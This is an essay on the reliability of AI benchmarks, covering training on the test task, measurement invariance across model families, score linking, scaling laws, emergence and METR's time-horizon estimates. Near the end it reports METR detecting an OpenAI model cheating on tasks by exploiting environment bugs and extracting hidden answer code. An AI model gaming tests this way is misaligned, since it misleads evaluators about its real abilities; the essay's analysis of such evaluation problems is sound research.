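Rankings of language models are less stable, and Hardt thinks one reason is that developers choose their own training data. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same images, but language model developers may include many exercises that resemble a particular benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from contamination because the model doesn't see the test items themselves, and they don't regard it as misconduct. A student who practises on past exam papers isn't cheating, but may score higher than a more able student who has never seen one.

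Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same examples of a task before testing it, so that all the models have had the same practice. They found that this largely removed "emergence", the seemingly sudden appearance of abilities when models reach a certain size. They also argue that differences in practice may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

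Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the remedy on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, or 76% agreement on which of two models was better, ignoring ties. With it, the average tau rose to 0.76, or 88% agreement. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

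Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of 0.55 with each other, lower than their average tau of 0.64 with tests of common sense. Afterward, their tau with each other was 0.84, while their average tau with other kinds of test was between 0.66 and 0.77. Equal practice therefore made the mathematics tests agree more with each other and set them apart from other tests, as Campbell and Fiske would want. However, this is only one pair of benchmarks, and most other categories did not separate so clearly. For example, language understanding tests agreed slightly more with question-answering tests than with one another.

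*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA with a method that doesn't need a set of training examples. Rankings on GSM8K and a closely related benchmark already agreed, and the method left them largely unchanged, as a good correction should.

Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models for their experiment. None started from a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for the largest systems. Fine-tuning also changes what a test measures to what the researchers call a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after preparation for the task. This is useful to a company that plans to train the model on its own data, but a company that will use the model as it is needs to know how well it does without that training.

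### What agreement between rankings leaves open

The more consistent rankings raise the problem of the general factor again. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores, and for 93% within one family of models. They could also predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning from how well it predicted ordinary text beforehand. The benchmarks may agree because they all measure the same broad quality. Any of them would then be a reasonable guide to which model is better overall, but their agreement would not show that a mathematics test measures mathematical reasoning.

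Desai and colleagues also compared rankings, so their results can be judged by Hardt's lower standard, which capability benchmarks mostly meet. Zhang and colleagues are less positive about the agreement they found before fine-tuning, but the two studies' results may be similar. They use different scales, and a Kendall's tau of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of roughly 0.7 if scores follow a normal distribution. Someone choosing the generally stronger model can therefore put some trust in capability rankings, but there is still little evidence about whether that model is stronger at reasoning in particular.

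Many safety benchmarks fail even the lower standard, because their rankings have little or no relation to one another. Zhang and colleagues included no safety benchmarks, and their remedy would be hard to apply to such benchmarks. Training every model to refuse the same harmful requests before a refusal test might well make the rankings consistent. But it could also hide the effect of the refusal training that developers do before release, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

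## Do test scores keep their meaning as models change?

Agreement between rankings is useful for comparing models that take the same tests at about the same time. Comparing this year's models with last year's, or a model with a human expert, also requires that a score mean the same thing for both. If newer models score 80% on a reasoning test where older ones scored 60%, they may reason better, but the scores overstate the progress if half of the gain comes from practice on that type of question.

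### Equal ability, equal chances

Psychometricians call the condition that makes such comparisons fair measurement invariance. For a single item, it says that

P(correct answer | ability, group) = P(correct answer | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Systems with the same ability should have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whatever their group. A group could be a developer, a family of related models, a generation of models, or humans as opposed to machines. When the condition fails for an item, that item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

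Suppose two models from different families both have an ability of 1 on the Rasch scale. One item has a difficulty of 0 for the first family but 1 for the second, perhaps because the first family's training data contained many similar questions. The first model then has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and the second has a 50% chance. One such item hardly matters in a test of 100, but with ten of them the first model will score about 2.3 points higher on average than the second, despite their equal ability.

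*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) calls this uniform DIF, because the first family's odds of success are about 2.7 times the second's at every level of ability. In non-uniform DIF, the advantage changes with ability, so an item might favor one family among weak models and neither among strong ones.

Two groups can have different average scores without any DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a benchmark of whether models refuse harmful requests. On average, 48 closed models passed 77.6% of the items, while 33 models classed as open-weight (free to download) passed 50.7%. The closed models may just be better at refusing. An item shows DIF if closed and open-weight models that are equally good at refusing have different chances of passing it. The analysis therefore matches models on estimated ability before comparing the groups.

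### Which items can testers trust?

Matching is circular because testers have to estimate ability from the same items they want to check. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five Rasch items. Three are equally hard for two groups, but the fourth and fifth are easier for group B, by 0.6 and 0.8 units.

The testers don't know this, and they choose the fifth item as an anchor, which means they assume it is fair and use it to line up the two groups' scales. Group B now looks 0.8 units abler than it is. The fifth item looks fair, the three fair items look 0.8 units too hard for group B, and the fourth looks 0.2 units too hard. This account predicts exactly the same answers as the true one, so collecting more answers to these items will not show which is right.

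Testers therefore need an assumption from outside the data. They could assume that most items are fair and line up the scales to make total DIF as small as possible. This gives the correct result in the example because three of the five items are fair. But if developers had trained newer models for most of the items in a benchmark, this method would make those items look fair and the rest look unfair.

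### What each level of invariance permits

Full invariance is a lot to ask for, so psychometricians also distinguish weaker forms. They often start from a simple model of the score on an item:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly it responds to the trait, much like discrimination in IRT. Its intercept is the expected score when the trait is at zero, which is similar to difficulty. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of measurement invariance, for which temperature scales are a rough analogy.

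| Level | What is the same in both groups | What testers can compare | Like comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same items reflect the same traits | Whether one broad description suits both groups, but no sizes | Celsius with Fahrenheit, where neither a reading of 20 nor a rise of 10 means the same |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | Differences within each group, and how the trait relates to other things | Celsius with kelvin, where a rise of 10 means the same but a reading of 20 does not |
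| Scalar | The structure, loadings and intercepts | Average levels of the trait in the two groups | Two Celsius thermometers |

Testers need the scalar level of invariance to claim that a new generation of models is more capable than the last. If practice added five points to every new model's score, testers could still compare the new models with one another, but they would overstate the new models' lead over older ones by five points.

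### Humans and language models

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* argues that we can't assume a test measures the same thing in language models as in people, a property called invariance. Psychologists choose and calibrate the items in a personality test using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model isn't part of that population, so the test will still produce a score, but the score may not describe a personality.

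Similar averages are weak evidence that people and models share a trait. On a five-point personality scale, human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Such tests score some questions in reverse, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equally many of each, its average is 3, which is within the human range. A better check is whether a model's answers vary together as people's do. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers did not.

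They say the warning also applies to comparisons between models, because evaluators use the same benchmarks on thousands of systems without checking that the items work the same way for all of them.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, which first appeared in 2023, is closer to the view of Sühr and colleagues than the two papers' opposing titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues object to reusing human tests on AI and interpreting the scores as if a person had earned them, but they want to use psychometric methods to build new tests for AI.

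*Conclusion*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook from Stanford University, supports borrowing psychometric methods. It reports that the Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well, although they were developed for people. But the Rasch formula could fit people and AI systems separately and still give the same item a different difficulty for each group. Such a difference may be why NIST found only a weak relation between question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for language models.

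### Do some items favor one family of models?

The most detailed test of invariance between model families comes from Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They used answers from thousands of open models, many of them adaptations of others, and looked for DIF among five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. For each of five benchmarks, the procedure was as follows:

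1. Split the models into two halves so that nobody who had published models had some in both.
2. In one half, account for differences in ability, allowing for many separate abilities, and estimate how much easier or harder each item still is for each family.
3. Within each topic and level of difficulty, keep the half of the items with the smallest differences between families. Weight these so that every topic and level counts as much as before.
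4. Rank the models in the other half with the remaining items, and count how many pairs change places. Then swap the two halves and repeat.
5. Do the same with 1,000 random selections of items that have the same size and the same mix of topics and difficulty.

The random selections matter because any shorter test has more sampling error, which makes some closely matched models change places anyway.

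The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the full and shortened benchmarks was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5 to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families changed places. The results were different for near-ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs that changed places with the selected items | Median for random selections |
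|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, close to half of the near-tied pairs changed places, about what chance would produce, so the original order barely predicted the new one. On WinoGrande, about a third changed places whether the researchers selected items for low DIF or at random. Its near-ties are fragile too, but this result is no reason to attribute that to the families.

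Family differences explain only part of the effect in the other four benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places more often than with random items, by about 10 percentage points. For models from different families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. When Zheng and Yang used another statistical method to account for ability, the pattern held, but the excess for different families fell from a range of 16.9 to 28.6 points to a range of 7.5 to 23.1, so its size is uncertain.

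No family gained from the selection on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang also caution that their results don't justify deleting the other items. An item may favor a family because that family is better at something the benchmark ought to test, and no statistical method is guaranteed to remove every real difference in ability. Still, for a buyer, a gap of less than one point between models from different families is poor evidence that one is better, even if the benchmark has thousands of items.

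It is unclear what the affected items have in common. Two language models compared the content of 250 of them with 250 similar items and found no reliable difference. The affected items may be more alike in their correct answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items and estimated how much each model's score depends on doing better or worse on items with particular correct answers. For example, a model that tends to answer "yes" would gain on every item where "yes" is correct, whatever the topic.

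The way developers choose items can also put some model families at a disadvantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, used models from five families to help select its items. The developers later rescored each family on items chosen without its own model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, grammar scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, while OpenAI's and Google's barely changed. Models in the same family seem to share some weaknesses, so a benchmark built around one model's failures can be unusually hard for the rest of its family.

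### Generations and languages

Zheng and Yang compared model families rather than generations, so they could not show whether an item measures the same thing in a new model as it did in an old one. Few studies have tested this directly. Desai and colleagues analyzed older and newer models separately, but they examined correlations between benchmarks rather than whether items keep their difficulty. *The Moving Target* followed four lines of open chat models through three generations each and found that scores on five trust-related benchmarks changed more than chance would explain. But the scores could have changed because the models themselves did, and the benchmarks are supposed to detect such changes.

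The closest work to a direct test is *Benchmark Drift*, Keao Xu's student project for Stanford's AI measurement course, *CS 321M* (2026). Xu analyzed 3,326 models from four architecture families and four quarterly cohorts. BBH's 24 subtasks had nearly the same order of difficulty in any two families (rank correlations of 0.952 to 0.983). Their order of discrimination, meaning how sharply each subtask separates strong models from weak ones, was less stable (0.634 to 0.933). On the seven subtasks of MATH-HARD, the two orders were about equally stable. Xu suggests that BBH covers more varied skills, and that families improve at these skills unevenly.

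This is modest evidence about model generations, because the correlations compare architectures and the four quarterly cohorts cover only about a year. Xu also used average scores on whole subtasks, which can hide changes in single items. A stable order of difficulty also does not rule out a problem that affects every subtask. If practice made every subtask one unit easier for newer models, the order would stay the same, but those models would all appear one unit more capable than they are.

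Translation allows a cleaner experiment, because the same models can answer the same items in several languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on mathematics problems in 11 languages and on general knowledge questions in seven. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the items fall in the same order in every language and values near 0 mean the orders agree no more than by chance. In mathematics, agreement was 0.544 for difficulty but only 0.185 for discrimination. The order of difficulty was fairly similar in German and Russian (correlation 0.718) but not in French and Telugu (0.190).

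Dhar and colleagues traced much of the instability to particular items, so the problem isn't just that some languages are harder for models overall. To check whether poor estimates could explain the unstable discrimination, they split the models in half and estimated the items again in each half. The results within a language agreed strongly. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

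Difficulty was more stable than discrimination in both Xu's results for BBH and those of Dhar and colleagues. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, which has to be equal even at the metric level. The evidence therefore casts doubt on this second level, while comparisons of average ability need the third.

### Linking old scores to new ones

Benchmarks wear out, and evaluators replace them, so comparisons over several years usually need a link between different tests. Psychometricians often use shared items. Suppose testers calibrate one test on models from 2024 and another on models from 2026, and each time they set the average model's ability to 0. Three items appear in both tests:

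| Shared item | Difficulty in 2024 | Difficulty in 2026 | Difficulty in 2026 if item C leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Average | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The items have not changed, so if they are fair to both generations, the average model must have improved by 1. The testers add 1 to every value on the 2026 scale, so a new model's ability of 0.3 becomes 1.3 on the old scale.

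If the solution to item C had leaked into the 2026 models' training data, the average difficulty would fall by 2, and the testers would add 2 instead of 1. They would then place the same model at 2.3, and every other 2026 model would also look one unit more able than it is, including any that never saw the leaked solution. This is the same problem as the bad anchor in Wallin and Huang's example, except that here the two groups are separated by time.

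Testers can instead link two tests through models that have taken both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this is easier with language models than with people, who can rarely answer every item. A downloaded model also stays the same, while a person who returns a year later has learned things. But a company may withdraw a model that people can reach only through its servers. An old model may also be too weak to help. If it fails every item in a new test, the testers learn only that its ability is below the test's range.

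*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same difficulty at both ends of a scale. When a model is far outside the range of those used for calibration, the test may have too few items near its level to place it accurately. The paper's method generates new items near that level as needed and links them to the existing scale.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add new benchmarks to a collection without changing old results. If evaluators re-estimate everything whenever they add a benchmark, the estimated abilities of old models shift, and published values are no longer comparable with new ones. The proposed method instead fixes the difficulty and discrimination of a set of anchor items and estimates only the values for the new benchmark. In tests on more than 400 models, 100 anchor items per benchmark were enough to predict a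 model's full score to within 2 to 3 points on average.

However, the researchers only simulated the passage of time, by adding existing benchmarks in random order. The experiment shows that the arithmetic of linking works when the anchors are stable, but not that they stay stable when developers release new generations of models. If evaluators have fixed an anchor's values, its recorded difficulty will stay the same even after its solution leaks.

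The same assumption affects the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) discusses the index alongside IRT, and the reasoning is similar, except that the index treats whole benchmarks as items. The index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare an old model with a new one that took different benchmarks, as long as other models connect the two sets of results.

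These connections also mean that new results can change the estimate for a model that nobody has retested, so anyone plotting a trend should take all the values from one edition of the index. A more serious problem would arise if developers began training specifically for a benchmark that links old models to new ones. That benchmark would become easier for new models than its estimated difficulty implies, and the index would count part of the change as a gain in general capability. Using many benchmarks limits the error from training for any one of them, but not from training that raises scores on most of them.

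### How many models does a check require?

Testers need data from many models to estimate how hard an item is. In Habba and colleagues' experiment on one collection of benchmarks, the predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could become impractical when the benchmarks were large. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions are common in AI, where a few models may be much stronger than the rest.

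Checking for DIF takes even more models, because testers must estimate each item's difficulty separately for each group. The HarmBench study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and no other pair of named developers had enough models. For a single item, if every model has a 50% chance of passing, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is √(1/(21 × 0.25) + 1/(11 × 0.25)), or about 0.74 units. The 95% margin of error is then almost 1.5 units. If an item gave one developer's models a 73% chance of passing and equally able rivals a 50% chance, its difficulty would differ by only 1 unit between the two groups, so the difference could easily go unnoticed. The models in the study passed nearly 90% of the items on average, which makes the estimates even less precise.

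Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that someone who builds a single model for a special task can track its progress on a custom benchmark but cannot fit a psychometric model to the benchmark results. Comparisons between the newest systems have much the same problem, because each leading developer releases only a few models in a generation. Many of the thousands of open models are adaptations of the same few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Evaluators who compare two generations of leading models will therefore rarely be able to check every anchor item statistically, and they have to protect the anchors in other ways, especially by keeping them secret.

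## Do AI capability scores follow quantitative laws?

Secret anchor items protect a scale from leaks, but they don't show that the scale measures anything real. Scientists came to trust thermometers partly because temperature appeared in simple laws. At constant pressure, any gas expands by about 1/273 of its 0°C volume for each degree of warming. If thermometer readings had been arbitrary numbers, it would be hard to explain why different gases followed the same rule.

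Toby Ord (2025) writes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the clear trend in one measure, the time horizon, suggests "it is measuring something real". The trend doesn't show what that is, because a regular trend in reasoning scores could come from model size or spending on training rather than from reasoning ability.

There is also a risk of mistaking a fitted curve for a law, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any data. Three tests help to tell them apart:

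1. Does the relation predict cases that nobody used to fit it?
2. Do its parameters stay the same for other groups of models and tasks?
3. Does it survive a change to another reasonable scale or metric?

### From training loss to benchmark scores

The best-known regularities in AI are scaling laws. They began with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

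loss = a × compute^(−b)

If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Developers can fit the formula to small models and predict the loss of a large one before they pay to train it, so the law can pass the first test.

Benchmark scores matter more than loss to most people choosing a model, but they are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed models from two earlier projects and found no predictable scaling law for most tasks, even with the training data and the text for measuring loss held constant. Some scores fell before they rose, some had no trend, and others jumped. A 2026 review, *Small-Scale Experiments*, reports that as few as 39% of those tasks scaled reliably. A law that held in one experimental setup could fail in another. Lourie and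 colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might overcome these difficulties.

The review also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, how well a model predicted ordinary text became a good guide to its benchmark scores once every model had been fine-tuned on the same tasks. Loss therefore seems to predict capability among models with similar training. Rival companies train on different data, most of it secret, so the relation is least dependable for comparing their models, which is the comparison buyers care about.

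### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, so if many abilities were emergent, there would be little hope of finding laws of capability.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarizes their argument that a metric like xⁿ can make steady progress look sudden. For example, if a model has to write a ten-digit number, gets each digit right independently with probability x, and receives credit only if all ten are right, its chance of receiving credit is x¹⁰.

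| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The chance per digit rises in equal steps, but the score stays near zero in the first half of the table and then rises sharply. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

Du and colleagues disputed this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), arguing that some of the smooth metrics do not measure the ability in question. For example, the probability a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question can rise even if the model gets no better at telling that option from the wrong ones.

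Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. One model can score much better than another even if both ignore the questions. For example, the first might always give option A 70% and the other three options 10% each, while the second gives all four options 25%. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, the first model's average Brier score is 1.02 and the second's is 0.75.

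Du and colleagues also compared models by training loss instead of size. They found that some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen to a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that this threshold remained even with continuous metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity, but not all of it.

Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on the scoring scale, and the right scale depends on the purpose. A bank that needs a correct ten-digit account number can't use one with only nine correct digits, so for the bank, a sudden jump in fully correct numbers is real. A forecaster should track the success rate per digit, because it starts rising long before the bank would notice any improvement.

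### METR's time horizon

The time horizon puts scores on a scale with a familiar unit. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

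Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the Rasch formula with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty, except that each agent has its own slope, β. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. As a METR researcher stressed in a January 2026 note on METR's website, the horizon describes how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own.

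Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days. When they required an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

The doubling time has been less stable across periods and task sets. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. At the new rate, horizons would grow about 17-fold in a year, compared with tenfold at the previous rate and 3.4-fold at the paper's original rate.

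Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a few days later, allows a rough test of prediction. Just under a year earlier, in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. From that starting point, a doubling time of 207 days predicts a horizon of about 3 hours for Opus 4.6, and one of 89 days predicts about 15. METR estimated 12 hours. The faster trend came closer, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Any doubling time between about two and five months would have given a prediction in that range. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

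### Corrections and other curves

Part of the uncertainty comes from how METR fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons (METR, 2026). Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to another 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

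Fitting a logistic curve can lower an agent's 50% horizon when its results improve. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real agent had failed a few easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower, which extended it toward longer tasks. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

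The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relied on noisier estimates for the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the scale more directly. It estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The paper's curves also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a version of METR's logistic model did, on all 12 measures.

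This weakens the claim that each doubling is an equal step, but not the evidence of steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's original chart. That is consistent with the roughly linear rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human times. METR's trend may be better evidence of steady growth in ability on these tasks than of growth in the length of work a model can do.

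The relation between how long a task takes humans and how often models succeed at it also varies by task type. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which this relation was weak for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A growth rate measured on software tasks that a program can grade may not apply to other work.

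### One model, three horizons

An estimate also depends on what testers count as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

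| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model at this level. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because an agent that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but the resulting figure, the lowest of the three, may be too low because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly.

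METR relied partly on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to interpret a noisy result, but if evaluators use the trend to judge which estimate is plausible, they can't also count that estimate as independent confirmation of the trend.

### A half-life for AI agents

In 2025, Ord proposed a stricter law, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This could be because a long task consists of many small steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. The agent's success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

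If the failure rate is *r*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = exp(−r × t)

Setting this to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of −ln(0.5)/r, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln(0.8)/r. The failure rate cancels when we divide one by the other:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.223 / 0.693 = 0.32

As a quick check, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a joint chance of 0.8³, or 51%. The prediction is unusually easy to test because it has no adjustable parameter. The ratio should be 0.32 for every agent, strong or weak.

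| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's law | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 estimate | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 estimate | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord used the 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He also drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents. By eye, they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves overall, with one parameter instead of two. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports the March 2026 figures, which are slightly closer to his prediction. METR's correction probably contributed to the change, because the old penalty had lowered 80% horizons.

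Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its estimated 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is less than a third of the predicted one. However, METR read both horizons off the same logistic curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately, and its estimates for this model predate the correction. At the extremes of the ranges METR gives for other curves, the 50% horizon would be 35% lower and the 80% horizon twice as long. They would then be 188 and 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29. METR gives those ranges for recent models in general, so this is not evidence that the law holds for Claude Opus 4.5, but it shows that a single pair of horizons can't refute the law. A fairer test is to fit rival failure curves to all the results.

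### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) did this with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to describe failures over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

The scale *s* is a length of time, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when *k* = 1, as in Ord's law, falls when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The ratio of the horizons becomes 0.32 to the power 1/*k*, so a *k* of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15.

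Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its low ratio had led him to expect a *k* closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models.

The Weibull and logistic curves fitted the data about equally well, with each doing better for seven models. They are nearly identical for success rates between 20% and 80% but differ greatly outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell very low failure rates apart. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time can't yet get a dependable horizon from either curve.

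In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) then challenged the inference that had changed Ord's mind. A falling curve across many tasks can't show that the failure rate falls within any of them. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half of the tasks of every length are hard, with a constant 50% chance that an agent fails in each hour, and half are easy, with a constant 10% chance. Overall, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks, 43% of three-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 16% in the fourth. It falls because the longer successes come mostly from easy tasks, not because the agent improves as it works.

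Zhao solves this by running the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs of a task carry the same risk as one two-hour run of an equally hard task. In our example, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed is the average of 0.5² and 0.9², or 53%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the failure rate fell during a task, two short runs would be riskier than one long run, because both would include the early period when failure is most likely, and if it rose, they would be safer.

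In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that the failure rate falls for any model. It seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older task suite. In the newer suite, it seemed to rise for three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare runs started at different times. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten strong models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, which can't be verified from the data. Even a real rise could mean that longer tasks are harder per minute, not that agents make more mistakes as they work.

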